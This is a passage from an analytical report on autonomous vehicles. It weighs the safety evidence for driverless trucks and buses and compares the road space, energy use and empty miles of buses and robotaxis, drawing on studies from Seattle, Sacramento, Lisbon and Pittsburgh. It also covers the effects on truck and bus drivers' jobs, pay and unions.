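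A safety case covers only the hazards its authors thought of, and they usually work for the company. Waymo uses its crash record to check its safety case after the cars are on the road. The record gives outsiders a reason to trust Waymo's process, and no truck developer has anything comparable yet.

Simulation lets engineers test rare events without waiting for them to happen. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more relevant to trucks, because in most fatal truck crashes the critical event is something in or entering the truck's lane. A loaded truck would probably do worse than Waymo's car, because it can't stop or swerve as quickly.

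Replays of past crashes also leave out any new crashes that the software would cause. Suppose a system prevented 90% of the fatal crashes that trucks have now, but caused 0.5 new ones per 100 million miles by stopping where no human would. The rate would fall from 1.58 to 0.66 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a reduction of 58% rather than 90%.

Waymo also cites a model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing slightly safer vehicles early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes the vehicles are already safer than human drivers, which truck developers can't yet show from crash data.

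### Buses, and the people who leave their cars

Driverless buses have an even shorter record. Karsan's buses have driven 250,000 kilometres (about 155,000 miles) autonomously, with safety drivers on board for much of it. At the rough rate of 3.7, driverless buses would need to drive about 80 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they are as safe as human bus drivers, which would take a thousand buses well over two years.

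Self-driving buses could bring only a small direct safety gain. Eliminating all bus crashes would reduce fatal crashes in the United States by less than 1%. Most of the people who benefited would be outside the bus. In 2024, crashes involving school transport killed 110 people, 17 of whom were aboard the school vehicle, according to NHTSA's *School-Transportation-Related Traffic Crashes*.

City buses are particularly dangerous to pedestrians because they have tall, flat fronts and large blind spots. The Amalgamated Transit Union, which represents bus drivers, estimates that every week a bus kills a pedestrian the driver couldn't see, Streetsblog California reports. Sensors could help a great deal, but an agency can add them to a bus without removing the driver. Automation could also cause harm through falls during hard braking and collisions like the one in Gothenburg.

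More frequent buses could also save lives by drawing people out of their cars, but the extra buses add some risk of their own. At the rates above, each additional bus-mile has to replace about 2.6 car-miles to offset that risk, unless driverless buses crash less than today's. Suppose a route goes from 3.5 to 4.5 buses an hour, each covering 11 miles, and gains 12 passengers an hour. If a quarter of them would have driven four miles each, the extra bus replaces 12 car-miles, or about 1.1 for each additional bus-mile. Overall risk would then rise unless automation cut the crash rate of all the route's buses by at least 13%, which seems achievable, though nobody has shown it.

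Safer cars would weaken the argument further. If robotaxis had 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers and carried the same 1.5 people, their rate would be about 0.19 per 100 million passenger-miles, half that of a human-driven bus. Moving passengers from robotaxis to buses might then save road space without saving lives.

In *Impact of Transit Priority and Transit Autonomy on Vision Zero*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Siciliano (2026) modelled driverless buses and street changes in Seattle. "Vision Zero" is the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the roads. The model uses a household travel survey to predict whether people walk, cycle, drive or take the bus, and then calculates how congested each street becomes. It assumes that deaths rise in proportion to miles driven and to the cube of average speed, but uses the square of speed for serious injuries.

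| Scenario | Median transit trip | Average driving speed | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 31.2 min | 24.6 mph | | |
| Driverless buses, three times the service | 27.6 min | 24.6 mph | +0.1% | −0.2% |
| Bus priority, present service | 29.4 min | 20.7 mph | −35.1% | −25.0% |
| Bus priority and three times the service | 25.1 min | 20.8 mph | −34.7% | −24.9% |
| Self-driving private cars, present buses | 38.9 min | 24.0 mph | +0.3% | +1.7% |

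Using driverless buses to triple service raised transit's share of trips by only 0.9 percentage points and cut driving by 0.9%. The remaining cars moved slightly faster, which cancelled the benefit. Bus lanes and traffic lights that favour buses did far more because they took space from cars and slowed them down. Seattle averages about 29 road deaths a year, so a 35% reduction would save ten lives annually. That reduction doesn't depend on automation, and Siciliano points out that the city could get a similar effect by giving the space to bike lanes or outdoor dining.

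Siciliano's result for driverless buses is too pessimistic about direct safety gains, because it assumes that automated vehicles are exactly as safe as human drivers. But it is optimistic about how much service agencies could add. Tripling service on the same budget would require cutting costs by two-thirds, and drivers account for about 42% of the cost of a standard bus in Munich. Saving all of that would pay for only 1.7 times the service.

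The 35% figure is also uncertain. Siciliano calls it directional because it rests on average speed across the city and varies widely with the assumed effect of speed on deaths. In the model, average speed falls by 14% even at night, when roads are emptier and more people die than in any other period of the day. Part of that fall may come from detours onto slower streets, which lower the citywide average without slowing cars on the wide roads where crashes are most likely to be fatal.

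## Road space, traffic and access compared with autonomous cars

How many people a lane of road can carry depends on three numbers:

people per hour = vehicles per hour × share occupied × people per occupied vehicle

A busy lane without traffic lights carries about 1,600 cars an hour. With 1.5 people in each car, that is 2,400 people. If 40% of the cars run empty, as autonomous cars can, the lane carries 1,440 people. Sixty buses an hour, each carrying 40 people, would carry 2,400.

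Most buses are much emptier than that. An American city bus carries roughly ten people, averaged over the day. Distances reported in *Will Shared Automated Vehicle Services Fill Transit Service Gaps?* (Zainal and Harper, 2026) imply that buses on Pittsburgh's weakest off-peak routes carry only two to four.

A bus with so few passengers is a good use of the road only if it displaces enough cars. Sixty buses in a reserved lane displace all 1,600 cars, but they displace far fewer in mixed traffic. Zainal and Harper use federal estimates of congestion costs, 21.2 cents per kilometre for a bus and 8.5 cents for a car, so a bus causes about as much congestion as 2.5 cars.

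The table shows how many people a bus must carry on average to match cars. The last row uses robotaxi data from Abdelhalim (2026), *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*. The energy column assumes an electric bus uses 1.3 kWh per kilometre and an electric car uses 0.2.

| Compared with | People per car, counting empty cars | Bus load to match, mixed traffic | Bus load to match, reserved lane with 60 buses an hour | Bus load to match on energy |
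|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with 1.5 people, never empty | 1.5 | 3.8 | 40 | 10 |
| Autonomous cars, 40% empty | 0.9 | 2.3 | 24 | 6 |
| Robotaxis in California | 0.75 | 1.9 | 20 | 5 |

In mixed traffic, a bus uses less road per passenger than robotaxis on almost any route. Even on Pittsburgh's nine weakest routes, where buses carry an average of 2.4 people, they use slightly less than robotaxis, though more than ordinary cars. A bus that often stops in the traffic lane holds up more vehicles. If such a bus counted as five cars, the loads in that column would double.

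A reserved lane is much harder to justify with a bus every five minutes instead of every minute. Each bus would need 100 people aboard, more than a standard bus holds, to move as many people as robotaxis in the same lane. Traffic lights lower that number to 50, because a lane whose lights are green half the time carries only about 800 cars an hour. A reserved lane therefore makes most sense where several busy routes share a street.

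Autonomous cars might eventually follow one another more closely. If that raised the flow of cars by half, robotaxis with today's average number of passengers would carry 1,800 people an hour, still fewer than the ordinary cars in the first example. Robotaxis would also need more kerb space than buses. If 1,200 passengers an hour were all going to the same station, about 860 robotaxis would pull up there each hour. If each stopped for a minute, they would fill 14 kerb spaces, whereas 60 buses could carry the same passengers using two.

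Buses have less of an advantage on energy than on road space, and a nearly empty bus wastes energy even where it saves space. An electric bus with ten people aboard uses 0.13 kWh per passenger-kilometre, about the same as an electric car with 1.5 people and half as much as a robotaxi. Diesel buses do worse. In Zainal and Harper's figures, fuel costs nearly 13 times as much per kilometre for a bus as for a car, so a bus would need nine or ten people to match robotaxis.

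### Empty robotaxis

Abdelhalim's data come from the reports that Waymo must file with California's regulator. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis made 13.8 million trips and drove 86 million miles in the state, with a passenger aboard for about 54% of those miles. The average trip carried 1.4 passengers.

The robotaxis carried a passenger for only 36% of their miles in the first month. That share rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025. A larger fleet shortened the drive to each pick-up, but the miles driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. If cars carry a passenger for 56% of their miles, replacing ten miles of driving with robotaxi rides creates about 18 miles of traffic. This is no better than Uber and Lyft, whose drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a fare, according to a study that Abdelhalim cites.

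More places to park could reduce the empty driving. Waymo announced in *Introducing transit rewards* (2026) that it would lease 40 parking spaces where cars can wait for arriving passengers at stations on Caltrain, the commuter railway south of San Francisco.

### Two experiments with chauffeurs

Privately owned autonomous cars could add traffic in other ways. Their owners could send them on errands or home to avoid a parking fee. Long trips would be less tiring, and people who cannot drive could travel alone. Before anyone could buy such a car, researchers at two University of California campuses tested this by giving households a chauffeur.

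*Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot in which 13 participants in the San Francisco Bay Area had up to 60 hours of chauffeur service over a week. Their cars covered 83% more miles than in the week before, according to Planetizen's *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect of Self-Driving Cars* (2019).

*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger experiment, which took place around Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020. The researchers gave 34 households a chauffeur for one week and nine households a chauffeur for two weeks, again for 60 hours a week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, with or without the family in it. Households paid for fuel, tolls and parking but not for the driver. A phone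 app and trackers in the cars recorded the households' travel during the experiment and in the weeks before and after.

| Households | Change in vehicle miles | Leaving out empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | +60% | +33% |
| Elderly | +121% | +101% |
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Often walked, cycled or used transit | +102% | +68% |
| Relied on cars | +27% | +7% |

Empty trips, with only the chauffeur in the car, accounted for 47.5% of the added miles. For most of those miles, the car was going home or to collect someone. About 18% of all the households' miles were empty, compared with 46% for the robotaxis. Trips on public transport fell by about 70%, although only nine of the households had been using it.

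The 60% figure could be too high or too low. Some families treated the week as a novelty, and a third of participants said they had moved activities into it. Leaving out trips that began or ended outside the region reduces the increase to 44%. Six of the nine households that had a second week drove less than in the first. But about half of the participants felt uncomfortable with a stranger in the car, and 70% thought they would have used a real autonomous car more. Every household already owned a car, so the experiment missed people who might gain the most.

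The sample was also small and unusual. About 88% of participants had a degree, and two-thirds said they couldn't wait for autonomous vehicles. If everyone had such a car, worse traffic would discourage some of the extra trips, an effect the experiment couldn't measure. The evidence that owners would drive more is convincing, but 60% is a poor forecast for a whole city. If one household in ten drove 60% more, household traffic would rise by about 6%.

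### What happens to transit ridership

The longest record comes from ride-hailing with human drivers. A University of Kentucky study of 22 American cities, described in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Study* (2019), found that bus ridership falls by 1.7% a year and rail ridership by 1.29% after Uber and Lyft enter a city. The losses accumulate, and the researchers estimated that San Francisco's buses had lost 12.7% of their riders this way since 2010. The effect of ride-hailing is harder to isolate because car ownership also rose in many American cities in the late 2010s, partly because loans were unusually favourable, as Walker (2026) notes in *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument*.

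The news site 48 Hills quotes a California survey of passengers in which more than half of ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or would not otherwise have happened. Public transport was the most commonly replaced option. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) quotes San Francisco's congestion report, which attributes about half of the increase in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing. According to the report, it is reasonable to expect robotaxis to add traffic too.

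Waymo argues that robotaxis and transit complement each other, and reports that more than half of its riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix use public transport. But that figure counts riders rather than trips, so it includes people who take a robotaxi to the station one day and instead of the bus the next. In September 2026 Waymo announced a credit of $2.85, the price of a San Francisco bus fare, for Bay Area riders who use both a robotaxi and transit within two hours. In *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026), transit advocates say the credit could do some good for regional rail but is no substitute for good bus service. Counting how many credits go to people who used to take a bus to the station would help show whether robotaxis complement transit or replace bus trips.

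### The Lisbon simulations

The case for autonomous cars looks much better if strangers share them. *How shared self-driving cars could change city traffic*, published in 2015 by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, describes a simulation in which fleets of self-driving cars replaced all of Lisbon's private cars and buses. Some versions used "TaxiBots", which several passengers shared at the same time, and others used "AutoVots", which carried one party after another.

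With TaxiBots and the metro, the city needed a tenth as many cars. According to the Sharing Cities Alliance, a network of city governments, total car travel still rose by 6% because the TaxiBots also carried everyone who used to take the bus. With AutoVots and no metro, the city needed half as many cars, but car travel rose by 89% over the day and by 103% at peak times. The trade magazine ITS International attributes the extra driving to detours, repositioning and the shift from buses. It also reports that every version removed the need for on-street parking, which takes up 20% of the city's road space.

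A year later the International Transport Forum added larger vehicles to its model. *Concepts and impacts of new urban shared mobility alternatives* (Martinez and Viegas, 2016) combined the metro with shared taxis and 8- and 16-seat "taxi-buses" that passengers book in advance. Vehicle-kilometres at peak times fell by 37% and carbon dioxide emissions by 34%. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, reports that people could also reach schools, health services and jobs more easily than with fixed bus routes, which the study predicts will disappear. When the Forum extended the model to the whole Lisbon region, emissions fell by 62%. The Forum's *Transition to Shared Mobility* attributes much of this to shared vehicles that take people to electric suburban trains.

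These results depend on people sharing. Simulated travellers accept the ride the computer assigns them, while Waymo's trips average 1.4 passengers. The simulations also replaced every private car in the city at once, which makes it easy to match several people going the same way. There would be far fewer matches if the fleet served only a tenth of all trips. A 16-seat vehicle that collects passengers along the way is also a small bus, so the 2016 results are evidence against fixed routes and large vehicles more than evidence for cars.

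### Replacing Pittsburgh's weakest buses

The case for small vehicles is strongest on routes where few people travel. In 2025 Pittsburgh's transit agency proposed closing 41 routes to fill a budget gap. Zainal and Harper estimated the effects of replacing the agency's weakest routes with driverless cars outside weekday peak hours.

The researchers ranked 96 routes by operating cost per passenger, using a year of boarding records from 2022. The records don't show where people got off, so the researchers drew trip lengths at random from a distribution fitted to a local travel survey. The study assumes that each passenger would take a separate car from one bus stop to another, with one remote operator for every 25 cars. It leaves out the cost of buying the cars because the agency would hire a company that already owned a fleet.

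| Over one year | Nine weakest routes | 41 weakest routes |
|---|---|---|
| Bus trips removed | 10,700 | 150,000 |
| Car trips added | 79,400 | 1.79 million |
| Bus distance removed | 324,000 km | 4.05 million km |
| Car distance added | 762,000 km | 16.9 million km |
| Operating saving | $3.75 million | $36.9 million |
| Change in congestion costs | $4,000 lower | $584,000 higher |
| Change in pollution costs | $1,000 lower | $39,000 higher |

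The cars save so much because buses cost about $60 per passenger on the nine weakest routes and $33 on all 41, compared with $12.50 for a car trip. Congestion gets worse when the cars drive more than 2.5 times as far as the buses did. On the nine weakest routes, where buses ran empty 11.5% of the time, the cars drove only 2.35 times as far.

But Zainal and Harper don't count the driving that cars do while empty, and they compare driverless cars with buses that still have drivers. Suppose instead that the cars ran empty as often as Waymo's do in California, and that automation cut the cost of the buses by a third, which is close to the upper limit for a standard bus in Munich.

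| Operating cost per year | Nine weakest routes | 41 weakest routes |
|---|---|---|
| Buses with drivers | $4.7 million | $59.3 million |
| Driverless buses | $3.2 million | $39.5 million |
| Driverless cars, never empty | $1.0 million | $22.4 million |
| Driverless cars, 46% of distance empty | $1.9 million | $41.8 million |

Cars are still much cheaper than driverless buses on the nine weakest routes, but slightly more expensive on the larger group. If automation cut the cost of a bus by only a fifth, cars would be a little cheaper on the larger group too. The added congestion would also be worse than the study estimates. On the nine routes, the cars would drive 4.4 times as far as the buses, so traffic would no longer improve.

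The study probably overstates the cost of the buses. It uses a cost of $14.64 per kilometre, so an average bus trip of 30 km on the nine weakest routes costs $442. At the national average of $150 per bus-hour, a trip would have to take nearly three hours to cost that much. Drivers' wages depend on time, and a suburban bus outside peak hours moves faster than average, so each kilometre should cost less.

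Ridership is also fixed in the model. An agency that replaced an hourly bus with cars on demand would attract more passengers, and each would cost it another $12.50, while an extra passenger on a half-empty bus costs almost nothing. Pooling rides would reduce that expense. Most existing "microtransit", in which an agency sends small vehicles on request, has human drivers. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026), a study based on a pilot in Atlanta, identifies an advantage of automation besides saving wages. For safety, agencies forbid drivers to use the dispatch app between stops, which makes the service less efficient, whereas a computer could reroute a driverless vehicle at any time to collect another passenger.

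### Disabled, rural and low-income passengers

The chauffeur experiment gives the strongest evidence of what autonomous cars could do for people who cannot drive. One participant in Sacramento could not drive because of a disability and had used public transport for every trip. With the chauffeur, this person's commute fell from an hour to half an hour, and weekly travel for social activities rose from 74 miles to 156. Elderly participants went out more at night and visited places they had avoided. These changes add vehicle miles, so a study that measures only vehicle miles would count them as harms.

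A more frequent bus would not have given them the same freedom, because they would still have had to walk to the stop. But an ordinary car is no use to somebody who cannot leave a wheelchair. American law requires transit agencies to serve wheelchair users, so Pittsburgh would need some cars with ramps and perhaps staff to secure the chairs. Zainal and Harper's costs include neither. Choosing a bus doesn't by itself solve the problem, since Tampere's driverless buses have no ramps.

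Walker argues that companies want the large number of customers that only cities offer, so small towns and the countryside, where isolated people could benefit most, appear likely to get autonomous cars last. The cars also still have difficulty with snow. A rural bus may also struggle to attract a supplier, but a public agency can pay for a service that would lose money.

According to Walker, Waymo charges about as much as Uber and Lyft or slightly more, which is too expensive for many people. Walker also cites an estimate that a Tesla robotaxi in New York would cost about 66 cents a mile, compared with 34 cents for the city's public transport. A smaller barrier is that riders must link a Visa card to Waymo's app to get the transit rewards. The opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that robotaxis serve people who already have several ways to get around. Waymo's own survey gives this some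 support, since over half of its riders use transit.

A car can still be the right vehicle for a poor passenger. In Pittsburgh the agency could charge the ordinary bus fare and pay the rest of the $12.50, which is far less than it now spends per passenger on the nine weakest routes. But low-income riders would lose if the agency closed the bus route and left them to pay the commercial price. Walker adds that motorists would lose too, because many people without a usable bus buy a car or get a lift from a relative, who may drive home alone and come back later.

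### Charging for road space

A city could charge every vehicle for the congestion it causes instead of favouring buses. At the federal rates that Zainal and Harper use, the charge per passenger-kilometre would be as follows.

| Vehicle | People aboard, on average | Charge per passenger-kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, average load | 10 | 2.1 cents |
| Car | 1.5 | 5.7 cents |
| Bus on Pittsburgh's nine weakest routes | 2.4 | 9.0 cents |
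| Robotaxi, counting empty driving | 0.75 | 11.3 cents |

On a 10 km trip, the robotaxi passenger would pay about 90 cents more than the passenger on an average bus, too little to persuade many people to take the bus. But these figures are averages for urban roads. On a crowded city-centre street, each vehicle delays far more people, so the charge should be several times higher.

Since January 2025, New York has charged most vehicles to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) finds that ridership was about 6.0% higher on the subway and 6.4% higher on buses than forecast without the charge. The city's transport authority reported a 12% rise for buses, but that figure doesn't account for existing trends. Total travel fell by much less than transit use rose, so many people seem to have changed how they travelled instead of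 staying at home.

Unlike a fee per passenger trip, a charge per kilometre would also cover empty driving. This matters where parking is expensive. Suppose an owner works ten miles from home and parking costs $20 a day. Sending the car home and back would use about $2 of electricity, and a charge at the average federal rate would add only $2.70 for the 20 miles. The owner would still save about $15, so to discourage the trip the city would need a much higher charge at busy times or a separate one for empty cars. Harb, Walker and Malik (2021), in *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle*, recommend discouraging empty trips, with allowances for elderly, disabled and low-income people.

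Road pricing is unpopular, but a bus lane can have some of the same effect by letting full vehicles pass the queue. To avoid favouring buses, a city could open the lane to any vehicle with at least eight people aboard. A taxi-bus carrying ten could use it, but a robotaxi with one passenger or a bus with three could not. The rule would be easy to enforce on driverless vehicles, because their cameras already show how many people are on board. But it would slow buses in quiet hours, when they carry the fewest passengers, and make their timetables less reliable, so a city might prefer to admit scheduled buses at all times and apply the minimum only to other vehicles.

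## What happens to bus and truck drivers

Most of the money that driverless buses and trucks would save now goes to drivers' pay. Drivers account for more than 40% of the cost of running a standard bus in Munich or an average American truck. A bus agency or trucking company can count all of that pay as savings, but society gains less if the driver ends up in a worse job or unemployed.

At Aurora's planned price, a trucking company would save about $15,300 a year by replacing the driver of an average truck. If that driver went from average heavy-truck pay to average delivery-truck pay, they would lose about $10,900 a year, 71% of what the company saved. The loss in wellbeing may be smaller than the loss in pay, because part of a long-haul driver's pay makes up for living on the road. The driver's loss is also easier to justify if the saving pays for more frequent buses than if most of it goes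 to a developer such as Aurora.

### Numbers, pay and turnover

The United States has about thirteen times as many heavy-truck drivers as transit and intercity bus drivers. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which excludes the self-employed.

| Drivers of | Employees, May 2025 | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer trucks | 2,062,040 | $59,710 |
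| Light trucks | 983,300 | $48,770 |
| Transit and intercity buses | 159,240 | $60,280 |
| School buses | 402,930 | $48,430 |

Bus drivers' pay depends heavily on the employer. In 2024, median pay for transit and intercity drivers was $63,140 in local government and $46,680 at charter companies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bus Drivers*. The median age is in the mid to late forties for truck drivers and the early fifties for transit bus drivers, compared with about 42 for all American workers.

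Large long-haul carriers often report turnover near 100% a year, but many of the drivers who quit join another carrier, and far fewer leave the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects 237,600 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is about 11% of the 2.2 million jobs, including those of self-employed drivers. For bus drivers of all kinds, annual openings equal 15% of jobs.

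In Japan, truck drivers work about a fifth longer than the average employee for somewhat lower pay. The law has capped their overtime at 960 hours a year since April 2024, and the government estimated that, without countermeasures, the country would be unable to move about a third of its freight by 2030. Driverless trucks would threaten fewer jobs there than in a country with a surplus of drivers.

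### Which truck drivers are at risk

The transfer-hub model replaces drivers on the motorway but keeps them at both ends of the trip. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a talk by one of the researchers who modelled the effects for the department, estimates that there are about 528,000 long-haul drivers, or 29% of all heavy-truck drivers. To get this figure, the researchers applied the long-haul shares from a 2002 vehicle survey to 2016 employment.

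In *Driverless?*, University of Pennsylvania sociologist Viscelli (2018) gave a lower estimate of 294,000 jobs at risk. Viscelli calculated driver numbers from major carriers' revenue and the average revenue per driver. The count includes only long-distance jobs with few specialised tasks, so it leaves out drivers who handle unusual cargo or equipment.

| Type of work | Drivers | Average pay | Turnover | Effect Viscelli expects |
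|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance, full loads for one customer | 211,000 | $47,000–$54,000 | High | Large losses |
| Long-distance, several customers' goods combined | 51,000 | $69,000 | Low | Large losses |
| Long-distance parcels | 32,000 | $60,000 | Low | Large losses |
| Containers to and from ports | 75,000 | $29,000–$35,000 | Low | Uncertain |
| Local pick-up and delivery | 878,000 | $36,000 | Varies | Strong growth |

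The 83,000 drivers who haul parcels and combined loads have some of the best jobs in trucking, and most belong to unions. They drive between company terminals, which are often close to a motorway, and rarely do much besides drive. If self-driving trucks could also handle the short industrial roads at each end, carriers would not need local drivers for these trips either. Aurora's direct runs between customers' sites are a step towards this.

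The number of jobs lost depends on where self-driving trucks can run. The hours drivers spend on trips of more than 150 miles can be estimated from the federal Commodity Flow Survey of 2017, which sampled 5.9 million shipments. Trucks that could drive every motorway in the continental United States in any weather would replace drivers for 94% of those hours. Trucks confined to the southern states would replace them for 10%. If those trucks could also run in the rest of the country from April to September, the share would rise to more than half. The hours include compulsory overnight rest as well as time at the wheel.

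Aurora's routes across Texas and on to Phoenix are closest to the southern case. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) reports that California began allowing tests of automated trucks only in April 2026. Actual operations are still tiny. *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs* (Knutsson, 2026) describes a fleet that could do the work of about 240 average drivers, or one in 2,200 long-haul jobs, if each truck covered 4,000 miles a week.

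### Can retirements and resignations absorb the losses?

Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* that carriers could shrink their workforce mostly by not replacing people who leave. They modeled the effects of long-haul automation on the whole American economy at three speeds of adoption. In the model, cheaper freight lowers costs for other industries, which then hire more people.

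| Pace | Driverless share of new truck purchases after ten years | Lay-offs of long-haul drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 19% | None |
| Medium | 48% | None |
| Fast | 75% | Over five years, at most 11,000 in one year |

Total employment rises by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs, and average earnings rise by $203 to $267 per worker per year. The gains are small and spread over everyone, while the losses fall on one occupation. Such models also assume that wages adjust and displaced workers move to other industries, so they are of little use for predicting what happens to a 55-year-old driver in a small town.

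The study excludes some cargo, such as hazardous materials, and border crossings, but its limit on how much trucking can be automated does not depend on the weather. It assumes the equipment costs $100,000 at first and eventually $50,000, which is less than Goldman Sachs's current estimate. According to the 2025 talk, the study's picture of the technology and industry is five or six years old.

The result on lay-offs depends most on the assumption that 10.5% of drivers will keep leaving the occupation each year. That would be about 55,000 of the 528,000 long-haul drivers. If Aurora roughly triples its fleet each year to reach its target of 30,000 trucks at the end of 2030, it would add about 20,000 trucks in 2030 alone, enough to do the work of 49,000 average drivers. Departures could just offset that loss of work, but not if competitors grew equally fast.

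Departures would probably also slow once carriers stopped hiring, because new recruits are the most likely to quit. If 10 of every 100 drivers are new and six of them leave within a year, while 5% of the other 90 leave, total turnover is 10.5%. With no new recruits, turnover would fall to 5%, and the workforce would take more than 13 years to halve without lay-offs, instead of about six. Lay-offs are most likely among parcel and combined-load drivers, who tend to be older and to stay in their jobs.

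### New jobs for each job removed

Developers point to new work in freight yards, control centres and local driving. The table estimates how much of this work one load would create. It assumes that trucks average 60 mph on the motorway and that, at each end, local driving takes an hour and yard staff spend half an hour on the truck. It also assumes that each remote operator looks after ten trucks, more than Aurora's operators did in 2025.

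| Motorway distance | Driver's hours now | Hours of work with hubs | Hours of work on direct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 miles | 6.0 | 3.4 (57%) | 1.6 (27%) |
| 500 miles | 10.3 | 3.8 (37%) | 2.0 (20%) |
| 1,000 miles | 18.7 | 4.7 (25%) | 2.9 (15%) |

With hubs, automating a 500-mile trip would therefore create a little over a third of a job for each job lost. Viscelli projects almost the same ratio, with at least 100,000 jobs created at hubs and 294,000 lost. Employment could fall by less than hours worked, because many long-haul drivers work 60 hours a week or more. If the new jobs were 40 hours a week, the ratio would rise to more than half. Repair crews would add some work.

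Even if cheaper trucking increased the number of 500-mile loads by half, the new work would come to only 56% of the hours drivers work now. Viscelli thinks local driving could eventually gain more jobs than long-haul driving loses, but much of that growth would come from online shopping, which would create delivery jobs even without driverless trucks.

The new driving jobs could also be worse. Carriers usually pay long-haul drivers by the mile and often pay nothing for waiting. At 60 cents a mile, a driver who covers 500 miles in just over eight hours and waits for another two earns $29 an hour. At the same rate, a driver who takes an hour to cover the 30 miles to a hub and waits for another hour would earn $9 an hour. Carriers would have to pay local drivers differently, and Viscelli fears they would treat many of them as independent contractors, as port haulage companies do now. Hubs would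 also be near cities, while many older truckers live in rural areas. But local drivers sleep at home, which could attract people who would never take a long-haul job.

A bus agency with one remote operator for every five buses would create a fifth of a job for each driver it replaced. Adding one attendant for every three buses would raise that to about half a job. An agency can't promise both to keep the same number of jobs and to make buses much cheaper, because putting an attendant on every bus would cancel the saving. With remote operators alone, increasing service by 29%, as in the worked example of the best frequency, would raise the fifth of a job to only about a quarter.

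### Is there a driver shortage?

If companies cannot find drivers, a driverless vehicle can fill a vacancy without putting anybody out of work. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, estimated a shortage of about 80,000 drivers in 2021. *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), by the truck developer Torc, cites the association's figures along with the government's economic modelling. *Road freight suffering global driver shortage, IRU reports* (Henry-Fellows, 2026) describes similar global findings from the International Road Transport Union, another industry body.

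The economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco disputed in 2018 that there is a lasting shortage of truck drivers. They found that the market for drivers works about as well as other markets for manual labour. It is often tight, but people enter the occupation when pay rises. In their view, the problem is in long-distance truckload work, where carriers constantly replace drivers who quit because of the pay and conditions. A carrier can have trucks without drivers even when plenty of licensed people would drive for more money.

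Pay data up to 2025 support the economists' view. Median hourly pay for heavy-truck drivers rose 2.1%, from $27.62 in May 2024 to $28.19 a year later, slightly less than inflation. In a severe shortage, carriers should have raised wages faster. However, the survey combines three years of responses, so it can be slow to show a change.

By autumn 2026 the market had tightened. Fong attributes this to a federal crackdown on commercial licences held by foreign nationals and to stricter enforcement of English requirements, which removed drivers while demand barely grew. *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the carriers surveyed worried more about finding and keeping drivers than about the economy. *Why Hiring Truck Drivers Is Getting Harder* (Lockridge, 2026) describes rising recruitment costs and renewed competition over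 pay. The government could end this shortage by changing its licensing policy, long before there are enough driverless trucks to fill the gap.

The evidence that driver vacancies harm the public is stronger for buses than for trucks. In a 2022 survey by the American Public Transportation Association, 71% of agencies had cut service or postponed increases because they lacked workers. Chicago ran fewer buses that year because it lacked drivers, then hired enough people to restore its timetable by the end of 2024. Better recruitment can therefore solve the problem if the agency has the money. A trucking company can raise its rates to pay drivers more, but a bus agency depends on fares and subsidies that politicians control, so its vacancies can last longer. Where the budget limits service, as in Pittsburgh in 2025, lower operating costs would help even if there were plenty of qualified applicants.

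### What the unions want

The Teamsters, the main truckers' union, want a trained person in every heavy automated truck. They backed California bills to require one, which the governor vetoed in 2023 and 2024. They have also sued over the state's new rules for automated trucks. The union argues that a person on board protects the public as well as jobs. It has many members in parcel and combined-load trucking, where automation threatens the best-paid work. Requiring a driver would protect those jobs but remove most of the reason to buy automated trucks.

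Viscelli examined two compromises. In one, a human driver leads a convoy of driverless trucks on the motorway. If two trucks followed each driver, this would remove two of every three motorway driving jobs but keep somebody nearby to deal with breakdowns. Viscelli thinks convoys could make many of the remaining jobs better. In the other, which the American Trucking Associations has favoured, every truck keeps a driver, who sleeps in the cab while the truck drives itself. Viscelli warns that carriers would use this to keep drivers working on broken sleep.

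Fong thinks automation will come slowly enough for drivers to organise first. The current driver shortage gives them bargaining power, which they could use to negotiate retraining and severance pay before carriers can replace them. But most long-haul truckload drivers have no union to negotiate for them.

The Amalgamated Transit Union and the Transport Workers Union likewise want a trained operator on every bus. They have more legal leverage than the Teamsters because transit workers have a federal protection that truck drivers lack. Under a provision of federal transit law known as Section 13(c), the Department of Labor must certify that workers are protected before an agency receives most federal grants. The protections preserve collective bargaining rights and existing benefits, and cover employees whose position gets worse because of a federally funded project.

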